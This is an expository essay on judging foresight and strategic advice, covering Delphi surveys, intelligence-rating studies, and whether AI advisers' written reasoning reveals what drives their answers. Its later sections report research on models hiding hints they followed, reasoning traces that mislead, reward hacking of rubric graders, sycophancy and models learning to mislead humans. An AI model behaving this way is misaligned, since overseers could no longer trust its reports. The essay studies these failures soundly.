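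Most foresight practitioners don't evaluate their work. According to the Association of Professional Futurists' *How are we Doing?*, an essay by the chair of the task force, van der Steen and van der Duin argued in 2012 that systematic evaluation could improve foresight and benefit both clients and the profession. Gardner and Bishop concluded in 2019 that evaluation happened in some cases but by no means most. When the task force surveyed the association's 500 or so members in 2021, 117 replied, and Gardner and colleagues put the share who evaluated their work at 30%. The true figure may be lower, since people who care about evaluation were probably more likely to reply. About a third of the obstacles that members named were shortages of money, staff or support, and roughly another third concerned purpose and use, including clients who weren't interested in results.

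Japan offers the best evidence on influence. Since the early 1970s it has run a national Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. The sixth survey covered 1,072 topics and drew 3,586 replies in its second round. Earlier accounts described the surveys as highly effective, but many were written by people who ran them. In a poll of private firms that had bought one of the reports, about 60% found it valuable for their research strategy, but these firms had already thought it worth buying.

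*Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* (Yoda, 2010) reports a survey of scientists and engineers who had taken part in foresight exercises and had less reason to praise them. The survey drew 561 responses about five exercises between 1996 and 2007. Only 11% of those who had joined the sixth Delphi thought its overall impact was strong or moderately strong, while more than 40% called it weak or moderately weak. Across the exercises, almost 80% considered the impact insufficient. Between 50% and 60% blamed a lack of effort by the government or a lack of public interest, and fewer than 5% blamed the method. In interviews, one participant complained that such studies were "just shelved".

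Timing explains some of this. Japan adopted its first five-year science plan in July 1996, and the second round of the sixth Delphi took place that December, so the survey could not have influenced the plan. The seventh Delphi finished only three months before the next plan. In both cases, a reviewer could have ruled out much of the supposed influence by comparing dates, without interviewing anyone.

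Yoda's results also show how much a measure of influence depends on who answers. Respondents from universities reported less impact than those from private firms, and people under 50 reported less than people in their fifties. University researchers were over-represented because their addresses were easier to find online, so the overall results may slightly understate impact. People who followed what happened after an exercise reported more impact, perhaps because they were better informed or because they were looking for it.

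Influence is a poor guide to quality, as it was for GPT-4o's personal advice. Governments can also cite advice that had no effect on a decision they had already made. Before the invasion of Iraq, an American official raised doubts about Curve Ball, the main source for claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". An evaluator who counted how often officials cited the intelligence would have rated it highly.

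### Whether raters agree

That failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the closest thing to a proper test of process criteria. The US Congress demanded better analysis in 2004, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responded with written standards for producing and evaluating intelligence reports. ODNI's *ICD 203* requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue clearly. These requirements resemble the Netzwerk's, although intelligence reports usually cover shorter horizons.

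*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) points out that the directive assumes that different people can apply its standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments.

In the researchers' first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London used a version of ODNI's scoring guide to rate 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students rating each report. Agreement between the students was only 0.29 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 would be perfect. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. The students' scores also correlated only weakly (0.29) with the ratings of more experienced evaluators. Another 36 students then did a practice exercise before rating reports, and their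 agreement was higher, at 0.61.

This is only weak evidence that training improved agreement. The 95% confidence intervals overlap substantially, running from −0.33 to 0.65 without training and from −0.10 to 0.89 with it. The researchers had also picked the second set of reports because the first students had disagreed about them most, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat even without training. Agreement also depended on the choice of weights, which supports Kuusi's reluctance to add up scores. When the researchers gave evidence and reasoning more weight than presentation, agreement fell to zero among the untrained students and to 0.49 among the trained ones.

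*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) is a larger study with firmer figures. Its 15 raters had postgraduate experience in the arts or humanities and had marked essays before. After two hours of training, each rated the same 64 reports over four days. The intraclass correlation was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor by the usual convention. It was 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

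Averaging helps because one rater's quirks partly cancel out another's. If a single rater's reliability is *R*, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is about

*kR* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*R*].

With *R* = 0.366 and *k* = 15, this gives 0.90, as the study found. If a ministry asks one official to grade a strategy paper, the score therefore depends more on the official and on chance than on the paper. With three officials, the score depends more on the paper than on the graders, and the extra cost is small compared with the cost of a reactor.

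Improving the criteria can raise reliability as much as adding raters. Dropping the item on charts and other visual information raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about the same gain as doubling their number. Several raters complained that the guide rewarded "box-ticking", because a report could earn marks for having a feature regardless of the feature's quality. One said a report had scored very highly without answering the question. Another noticed that an author who gave a probability without explaining it could score higher than one who tried to explain it and made a mistake.

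These raters were not intelligence officers, and the problems included all the information needed to solve them. Real reports are messier, and a scenario study about 2050 is messier still, so raters could well agree less when they judge foresight.

Futures studies appears to have no equivalent test. No one seems to have given the same scenario studies to independent raters and measured how far they agree on the Netzwerk standards or the six Futures Map criteria. The task force's bibliography on evaluating foresight sorts its 73 entries by method, stage, outcome and type of user, but has no category for agreement between raters. Kuusi and his colleagues admit that the field still has to work out how to measure good foresight.

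### Whether good process predicts accuracy

Raters can agree with each other and still reward the wrong things. Neither of the two studies of *ICD 203* tested whether reports with high scores were more accurate. For the item called "makes accurate judgments and assessments", raters record whether a judgment is unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, but don't check it against the facts. The scoring in the larger study gave the most marks to unconditioned judgments. An adviser who wrote that Cape Town's taps would run dry would have scored higher than one who wrote that they would run dry if people kept using water at the same rate, although the second statement was the better forecast.

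The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers have called the agencies' faith in such standards a "massive institutional bet". National Intelligence University (2024) reports that supporters and many critics of the directive accept the more cautious view that the standards are necessary for good analysis but not sufficient, and that they improve the weakest work more than the best. This is an opinion rather than a test result. If it is right, process scores should help a ministry reject a careless adviser, but they won't help it find the best of several careful ones.

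The evidence for specific techniques is also patchy. *ICD 203* encourages analysts to use methods that expose bias, and many use structured techniques such as listing their assumptions or comparing rival hypotheses. Marcoci and colleagues cite Coulthart's review of twelve such techniques. Researchers had studied only six, and only three had credible studies behind them. One of those three had worked consistently. Chang and colleagues add that a technique that cures overconfidence might cause underconfidence, and that splitting a hard judgment into many steps creates more chances for error.

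A direct test would compare process scores with later results. Disagreement between raters would make a real link harder to detect, because the observed correlation is at most the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability. If the true correlation between good process and accuracy were 0.5, researchers using one rater per report would observe about 0.5 × √0.366 = 0.30 and would need around 85 reports for an 80% chance of detecting it. With fifteen raters per report, they would observe 0.47 and need only about 33 reports. Foresight has many potential raters but very few reports with known outcomes, so it makes sense to spend the money on raters.

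The invented problems in the studies by Marcoci and colleagues had known solutions, so researchers could start by checking whether the reports with high scores also reached the right answers. This test would provide little evidence about how well process scores work for questions about 2050, but a score that failed even this test would be hard to defend.

### Whether foresight should be judged as prediction

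Many futures researchers would say that such a test measures the wrong thing. On a constructivist view, people build pictures of the future from present knowledge and values, and those pictures are meant to improve what people do now. *Criteria to Assess High-Quality Food Systems Foresight in Africa* (2026), a guide from the Forum for Agricultural Research in Africa (FARA), takes the firmest position, saying that evaluation "should never focus on predictive accuracy because the future is unknowable". Gardner and colleagues likewise say that predictiveness is not a desired impact of foresight. FARA's nine criteria include inclusiveness, ethics, communication, adequate resources and a place for foresight inside institutions. Only a few concern the strength of a study's arguments for its conclusions.

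Shala (2015), in *A new path in foresight validation?*, offers a philosophical defence. Futures researchers can hardly repeat a scenario exercise the way laboratory scientists repeat an experiment, and they don't intend to. Shala turns to the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it allows criticism to change its conclusions. On this account, foresight can be more or less objective long before anyone knows what happens, so long as critics can respond and authors revise their work in light of the criticism. This gives argumentative verification a theoretical basis and explains why a confidential study with no outside readers deserves less trust.

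There are good reasons for this position, because a warning can prevent what it describes and scenarios are meant to contradict one another. Judging each scenario as a failed forecast would penalize people for writing scenarios as intended.

Some parts of the future can be predicted, though. Kuusi, who shares much of the constructivist outlook, regrets that Amara opened his 1981 article by declaring that the future is not predictable. People can predict systems that follow stable rules, such as the planets, much more precisely than systems that learn and change their behaviour, such as voters and companies. Most strategic questions involve both kinds of system. A pension ministry can estimate fairly well how many people will be 40 in 2046, because almost all of them are already 20 today, but it can't predict how they will vote.

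Advice about action also depends on prediction, even when the people giving it don't acknowledge this. A government that builds reservoirs instead of flood walls after a scenario workshop is betting that drought is the more serious risk. If nothing could be known about the future, there would be no reason to think the workshop had left the country better prepared. FARA calls for foresight to support decisions and build resilience, and it can do neither reliably unless some of its claims about what could happen are true.

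A fairer test would be whether the scenarios included the developments that turned out to matter. It would need a penalty for vagueness, since a team could otherwise pass by describing every possible future. Among the field's own standards, the closest to such a penalty is Kuusi's preference for explaining the facts with as few scenarios as possible.

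## Whether an AI system's reasoning can be judged in the same way

Futures researchers wrote their process criteria for people. A ministry that applies them to a language model is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. A good process tends to produce good advice.
2. The reasoning an adviser writes down shows the process behind the advice.
3. Graders can tell good reasoning from bad when they read it.

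If all three are true, a high grade for written reasoning is evidence that the advice is good, even though nobody will know the outcome until 2046. Each premise is uncertain for people too, since neither study of the American intelligence standards tested whether high-scoring reports were more accurate. For language models, researchers have at least run experiments on each premise.

Models also give graders more to read. Many now write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the answer and often runs to thousands of words. It reads like someone thinking aloud.

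### Training on the process

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, proposed that developers should supervise how AI systems reach their results rather than the results themselves. They were concerned with long-term questions, including AI policy and forecasts over several decades, for which outcome data are very expensive or impossible to collect. They argued that developers who train only on outcomes will therefore get systems that excel at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. They also feared that a capable system would learn to make its outcome measure look good without doing the job.

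One of their examples is an AI business adviser. A developer could train it on company returns, so that it learns to make whichever decisions look best in hindsight. Under process supervision, it would learn to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help examine them. Process supervision requires someone to break the task into steps that each make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements help, for instance, a system might define the question, search for trials, discard the unreliable ones and combine the results of the rest.

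Stuhlmüller and Byun compare judging an AI system by its reasoning to trusting the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. But nobody can test a step like "estimate how Russia will respond" many times in advance, as engineers can test a motor before launch. Stuhlmüller and Byun call reducing long tasks to short ones a fundamental problem. They also admit that machine learning systems trained on results have historically tended to beat carefully structured ones.

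Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school arithmetic. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. They got the answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among the correct answers, human checkers found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. Those two figures are rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both checkers had to agree on a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

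Chess shows more clearly that a model's choices can improve while its reasoning gets worse, because a chess program can check every claim the model makes about a position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to analyse several moves and then pick one. Rewarding only strong moves raised the rate at which the models found the best move from 21% to about 54%, but their written analysis got worse. One model chose the move its own analysis rated highest 98% of the time before this training and only 31% afterwards. Anyone grading the analysis would have concluded that the model was getting worse at chess. When the researchers also rewarded accurate claims, the models played just as well and their moves matched their analysis about 98% of the time.

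Supervising the process can also improve results. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding step checks improved performance by 4–5% on problems harder than those in training. The two kinds of supervision overlap. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for judging whether a solution's final answer was right also became good at finding faulty steps.

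All these experiments had an answer key, which a thirty-year energy strategy lacks. Without an answer key, a grader has to reward steps that look right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model trained this way may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### WorldReasoner

Forecasting real events is closer to strategy than chess is. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that forecast correctly also use better evidence and causal reasoning. It used 345 questions whose outcomes were already known, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and 248 that an AI system had written from news reports. Half the questions had horizons of 86 days or less.

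For each question, the model receives a simulated date, usually halfway between when the question opened and when it resolved, and can search only articles from before that date. It then gives an answer, a probability and its sources. In some settings, it also produces a graph of the events it predicts will cause the outcome.

A separate AI system that knows the outcome collects articles and builds its own graph of the events that led to it. The researchers score the forecaster's process against this material in two ways. Source precision is the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in the hindsight collection. Key-event recall is the share of the five most influential events in the hindsight graph that also appear in the forecaster's graph, with similar wording and dates no more than a week apart.

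The main experiment ran six models on 120 of the questions. For each model, the researchers left out questions that opened before its training data ended, because the model might remember the answers. GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all the questions correctly from memory, but only 52.7% of the remaining questions. The results below cover 525 pairings of a model with a question.

| Setting | Correct answers | Source precision when right / wrong | Key-event recall when right / wrong |
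|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.7% | – | – |
| Memory and causal graph | 56.6% | – | 5.1% / 4.7% |
| Search | 68.8% | 63.7% / 61.5% | – |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 62.6% / 48.0% | 10.8% / 8.0% |

Searching helped the models, but drawing a graph of the causes did not. When models only searched, the quality of their sources hardly differed between correct and incorrect forecasts. When they both searched and drew a graph, it differed by almost 15 points, which is some evidence that good process goes with good forecasts. Correct forecasts included only slightly more of the five key events, an average of 0.54 compared with 0.40 for incorrect ones.

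Even the 15-point gap may overstate the link, because the system that chose the hindsight articles had access to the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a bill will fail and cites reports about the bill's opponents. If the bill passes, the hindsight collection will probably favour reports about its supporters, so the model will score poorly however careful its reasoning was. This resembles the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people. The hindsight graphs also contain errors, and human reviewers accepted only 336 of the 492 events they checked. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the pattern was sometimes reversed, with wrong forecasts citing more relevant sources than right ones.

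A ministry couldn't use these scores on advice about 2046 anyway, because nobody can build the hindsight graph until then.

### Whether the trace shows what drove the answer

Researchers can test the second premise by adding a misleading clue, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, to an exam question and checking whether the model follows it. If it does, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the clue.

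*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models followed the hint to a wrong answer 10,506 times. In 55.4% of those cases, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. When models deferred to a professor, they disclosed it in both places 59% of the time. They disclosed the use of improperly obtained answers much less often.

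These figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords. A trace can contain the word "pattern" without referring to the hint, or refer to the hint in other words. Even so, a ministry will often miss what influenced a report if it reads only the finished text, and will sometimes miss it even after reading the trace. In a 2025 Anthropic study that Young builds on, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, suggests that the result depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. A model that discloses its reasoning on exam questions may therefore disclose less of it when advising on energy.

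A reasoning trace can mention the right things and still mislead readers about which ones mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps mattered. They had a model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both read like routine self-checks, but the first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

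The researchers then asked other language models to pick out the important steps by reading the trace. The best judge scored only about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the data. Larger judges did better, so the strongest current models might too, but they would still be looking for very rare steps, since only 1.8% of steps in the main set of traces made a real difference.

Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 descriptions of everyday moral disputes in which readers strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The model sided with the writer in 37% of cases without a cue, and in 95% when the prompt included a cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong. The proportion of reasoning traces with at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58% to 15%, so although the model still wrote out its reasoning, the cue had usually already determined the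 answer.

Du and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model's reasoning trace tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as it might for a long calculation. Strategic advice often doesn't meet this condition, since a model can recommend a diverse energy supply, for example, without working anything out.

The cause of an AI system's answer matters when readers can't check the answer from its argument alone. Some would say the cause never matters, because under the argumentative verification that German-speaking futures researchers favour, critics can test an argument's claims and how they fit together, whatever led the author to write it. That works for a mathematical proof, which contains everything a reader needs to check it. But the case for four new reactors is a selection from hundreds of considerations, and a capable writer could probably make a respectable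 case for gas instead. If a hint settled the answer first, readers may see only the considerations that support it.

### What graders reward

The effort of writing a careful paper used to support the third premise. Suppose that 80% of well-informed human authors produce a careful-looking paper and only 20% of badly informed ones do. A reader who started with even odds should then be 80% confident that the author of such a paper is well informed. Now suppose that 99% of good AI advisers and 97% of bad ones produce equally careful-looking papers. The reader's confidence that the adviser is good should rise only from 50% to 50.5%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a sign of quality can lose nearly all its value even when the papers look the same as before.

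Using another language model as a grader doesn't restore that value. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how far models trusted sources that described their methods in different ways. Models responded to the style of the description but not to whether the numbers made sense. On the study's trust measure, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of those with valid ones for every model, and letting the models reason first didn't help. Human graders have weaknesses too, including openness to persuasion.

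Training a model on the grades can make matters worse. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is usually the weighted share that a grader marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak or a strong AI grader and checked its grades against a panel of three leading models.

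The weak grader's scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. All three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that, according to the weak grader, the model had just begun to satisfy. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

Graders repeatedly gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied what they should have stated, or were only loosely on topic. For example, a strategy rubric might require a paper to name the main risk and explain how the government would notice it early. A grader that gave full credit for naming the risk alone would teach the model to leave out the explanation.

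Even with a better grader, the rubric may leave out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less factually accurate, concise and relevant, and their overall quality was lower. Similarly, many of the process criteria for foresight concern whether something is present, such as stated assumptions or several scenarios.

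*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. A ministry could adapt the first method by varying its criteria and keeping them private, but it would still need to know which criteria are associated with good advice.

### Fashionable advice for every company

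Romasanta, Thomas and Levina took a different approach in a 2026 study, published in *Harvard Business Review* as "Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got 'Trendslop' in Return". They varied the case and looked at whether the advice changed. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, they gave seven leading models seven strategic dilemmas, each with two options. A company might have to choose between standing out with a distinctive product and competing on price, or between automating jobs and using AI to support the people who do them. The other dilemmas were about:

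- exploring new business or exploiting existing strengths
- centralising or decentralising
- the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change

The researchers varied the type of company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording of the request, sometimes asking for the pros and cons. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that they ran 15,000 simulations in total, on models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

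On most of the dilemmas, the models kept choosing the same option. Almost all preferred distinctive products to low prices and supporting workers to automating their jobs. They favoured the long term even when a company's survival might depend on short-term measures. The models differed notably only on the choice between exploring and exploiting. Describing the company in detail weakened these preferences only modestly. When the researchers didn't force a choice, models often recommended both options at once, which strategy scholars consider risky because it leaves priorities unclear.

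The researchers blame the training text, where words like "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" has unpleasant ones. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, likewise traces the strengths and failures of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. Both explanations are plausible. One test would be to describe the low-price strategy in attractive language and see whether the models begin to recommend it.

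The study doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Perhaps most companies should offer something distinctive, in which case a wise adviser would often recommend it. It is more serious that the details changed the advice so little, since low prices are sometimes the right strategy. They may be the only option for a cement maker whose customers care only about price. Human consultants follow fashions too, and the researchers compare the models to a junior consultant "parroting what's popular rather than what's right for a particular situation". Finding out whether the models or human consultants are worse would require giving both the same cases.

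The researchers warn that a model can sound as if it has tailored its advice to a company while steering every company towards the same few ideas. A process grade could easily miss this problem. A grader who read one memo would see good reasons for a distinctive product but could not know that the model had given a cement maker the same recommendation.

### Checks on the advice itself

Some checks still work because they don't depend on how well the adviser writes. The simplest is to open the sources and see whether they exist and support the claims. In *WorldReasoner*, reviewers found that the cited article didn't support the event in 60 of 492 cases, and that another 26 events appeared to be fabricated. If 12% of an adviser's citations failed to support its claims, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. This check is better at detecting fabrication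 than bias, because accurate citations can still be one-sided.

The other checks require asking the question more than once. A tester can change a fact that should affect the recommendation and see whether the recommendation changes, or change an irrelevant detail and see whether it stays the same. Repeating the original question shows how much the answer varies by chance.

The £1 billion gas reserve is a convenient case because the right answer is known. The government should buy the reserve, because there is a 30% chance of a cut-off that would do £10 billion of damage. Suppose a ministry puts five versions of the case to two AI advisers, 60 times each, always in a new conversation. The results in this table are invented.

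| Version of the case | Right advice | Adviser A recommends buying | Adviser B recommends buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Buy | 57 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| A second pipeline cuts the possible damage to £2 billion | Don't buy | 55 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| The reserve costs £4 billion | Don't buy | 54 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| The briefing calls the reserve an "old-fashioned stockpile" | Buy | 24 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
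| The briefing adds that the minister dislikes the idea | Buy | 19 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

On the original question, the advisers look equally good and steady, and their memos might earn the same marks. The altered versions show that Adviser A hardly responds to the costs and benefits but responds strongly to wording and to the minister's wishes. Adviser B's recommendations follow the facts. It recommended buying slightly less often when the minister disliked the idea, but the drop from 56 to 52 could easily be due to chance.

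Running each version 60 times is reasonable because it gives a tester about an 80% chance of detecting a change that lowers the share of recommendations to buy from 90% to 70%.

The tester can learn more by gradually changing a fact, such as how much damage the reserve would prevent. With a 30% chance of a cut-off, the £1 billion reserve is worth buying if it would prevent more than about £3.3 billion of damage (£1 billion divided by 0.3). An adviser that recommends it only once that damage reaches £8 billion is responding to the facts but giving too little weight to the risk.

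Real strategies rarely have such a clear threshold, but reviewers can usually agree on the direction in which a new fact should move the advice. For example, a second pipeline should never make the reserve more attractive. Reviewers should write down the expected direction before they see the answers, because otherwise they may accept whatever explanation the model gives. They also have to agree on which facts are irrelevant. A minister's dislike could reflect secret intelligence, so the briefing should say that the minister knows nothing the adviser doesn't.

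An adviser can pass every version of this test and still be wrong about the risk, because the 30% figure came from the briefing and the test doesn't check it. If the ministry instead asks the model to estimate the risk, the test can show whether the model revises its estimate sensibly in response to new facts, but not whether the initial estimate was accurate.

Developers could train models to pass tests like these, as they do with rubrics, but memorising answers would be harder because a tester can invent new facts for every model and change them in either direction. A model that reliably responds correctly to facts it has never seen has learned at least part of what a good adviser does.

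## Review by experts

A ministry that wants to check an AI adviser's estimate of a risk will usually turn to experts. It could ask them for their own forecasts, have them review the AI's memo, or treat their answers as the standard the AI should match. Experts may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

### Forecasts from a panel

In Japan's Delphi surveys, experts predict when new technologies will arrive, such as the first fusion plant to supply a national grid. In the first round, each expert privately names a year. The organisers then work out the median (the middle answer) and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. In the second round, they show the same experts these figures and ask the question again, and anyone can change their answer. Organisers can add rounds until the answers settle, though Japan has generally stopped after two. The answers are anonymous,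 so a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor without embarrassment.

The answers tend to converge because some people adopt the mainstream view, as Yokoo explains in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011). They may have a good reason. An expert forecasting the arrival of fusion power might see that colleagues expect a later date and remember that the test reactors are behind schedule. But answers also converge when people simply conform. If five experts answer 2035, 2039, 2045, 2055 and 2075, and each then moves halfway towards the median, their new answers are 2040, 2042, 2045, 2050 and 2060. The middle range has shrunk from 16 years to 8, which makes the panel look twice as certain, but the median is still 2045. If fusion arrives in 2070, the panel's forecast is 25 years too early, just as it was before the experts changed their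 answers.

Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, measured how experts' answers changed when a 2014 survey of 932 topics was repeated. Among people who answered both rounds, the middle range of dates for when a technology would first work narrowed by more than a year on 38% of topics and widened on 6%. The range for when Japan would put it to use narrowed on 48% and widened on 9%. Experts left 85% of their dates for technical feasibility unchanged, moved 11% closer to the most common answer and moved about 5% further away. They hardly ever changed their minds about how important a technology was.

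These figures can't show whether the experts were learning or conforming, but one pattern looks more like conformity. On about two-thirds of the topics, the first-round median for feasibility was exactly 2020 or 2025, which suggests that many experts were picking round numbers. Revised answers then tended to cluster about ten years ahead for feasibility and fifteen for use. New knowledge about medicines, ocean research and cybersecurity would be unlikely to point to the same dates.

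Fewer than half of the 4,309 first-round respondents came back for the second round. On about half of the topics, the people who dropped out had given a median feasibility date more than a year earlier or later than the people who stayed. Many of these groups were small, and the difference was statistically significant on only about a tenth of topics. Still, a panel's opinion can appear to change partly because its membership has changed.

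Convergence can also hide the best forecast. In a survey a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents hinted at an early breakthrough, but the combined result could not reflect their views. Just before scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, a panel's median date for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. For this reason, the organisers of the 2014 survey based their main analysis on the first round. About 70% of the topics in the first five surveys eventually came true, at least in part, but we can't credit the second round for that without comparing the accuracy of both rounds.

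In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) analysed Japan's fifth survey and concluded that panels made up only of experts would give more reliable results. They could not yet compare most of the forecasts with outcomes, because the survey looked ahead as far as 2020. Specialists are also scarce. In the 2014 survey, around 60% of the answers on a typical topic came from people who rated their own expertise in it as low.

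A ministry could run a Delphi survey with language models as the panel, but fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably make the same mistakes. The second round, which asks panelists to reconsider their answers, would be especially hard to interpret. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may treat a request to reconsider as a sign that its first answer was wrong, and change it even when the person asking is mistaken. The ministry could test for this by showing some copies a false median and measuring how far their answers move toward it.

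### Ratings before and after the work

Reviewers often disagree about the same piece of work. In the larger test of the American intelligence standards, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.37. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between one evaluator's judgments of programs and another's, even though programs ought to be easier to judge, since they either work or don't. Adding reviewers averages out their individual quirks, but not an error they all make.

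An experiment with research ideas shows how large a common error can be. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with ideas that experts had already rated without knowing who wrote them. The ideas were all for new ways of prompting language models. Some came from human researchers and others from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out; 19 received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

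| Score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation between the two scores, human ideas | Correlation between the two scores, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

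Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four scores before anyone tried them. Afterwards, the human ideas had higher averages. Their lead could be due to chance when each project counts once, but the AI ideas fell further than the human ideas on every score, and that difference is statistically significant.

Once the ideas had been tested, the overall score fell by 0.63 for human ideas and 1.98 for AI ideas. If reviewers had only been too generous to untested ideas, both scores should have fallen by about the same amount. The difference is direct evidence that the early ratings failed as a stand-in for the later ones, because the same rating meant something different for human and AI proposals. A funder who trusted the early ratings would have favoured the AI ideas and probably gained nothing by it.

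The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Early reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Later reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. Some proposals also included attractive plans that were too expensive to carry out. Six AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead. One reviewer had singled out such a plan, with native speakers of several languages, as a possible major contribution. However, leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result.

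The correlations between early ratings and later scores are more worrying for a ministry than the averages, because it has to choose among several proposals. Most are close to zero, but they are imprecise because there were so few projects. For the overall scores, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas. Early ratings might therefore have modest value that the experiment was too small to detect. The later scores were also opinions, though the people who gave them could see the results.

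Newer models may propose much better research than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so the experiment doesn't show whose ideas are better now. Its findings about reviewers will probably hold for longer. The reviewers were specialists judging small projects in their own field, with results only months away. Reviewers of a thirty-year energy strategy know less about how it will go and won't have results to correct them so soon. A ministry could use part of the method by testing pieces of a plan before rating the whole, for instance by asking a contractor to price the first reactor.

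### Agreement with experts as a benchmark

Many evaluations check whether an AI system gives the answers that experts would, rather than having experts review its answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compares a language model's scores with investors' scores for 138 plans from a start-up competition at an elite business school. Between three and five venture capitalists and other investors had judged each plan. The model scored each plan three times on the same ten criteria, and the average of its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' scores. The correlation was similar for plans that entrants submitted after the model's training data ended, so memory doesn't explain it.

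The correlation of 0.52 means that the model's scores account for about 27% of the variation in the investors' scores (0.52 squared), not that the model and the investors agreed about 52% of the plans. The correlation was strongest for finances (0.57) and the team (0.46), and weakest for how innovative the idea was (0.21).

Some of the gap must come from disagreement among the investors. If they were only as consistent as the raters of intelligence reports, the average of four investors' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.7. Even a model that predicted their shared opinion perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with that average.

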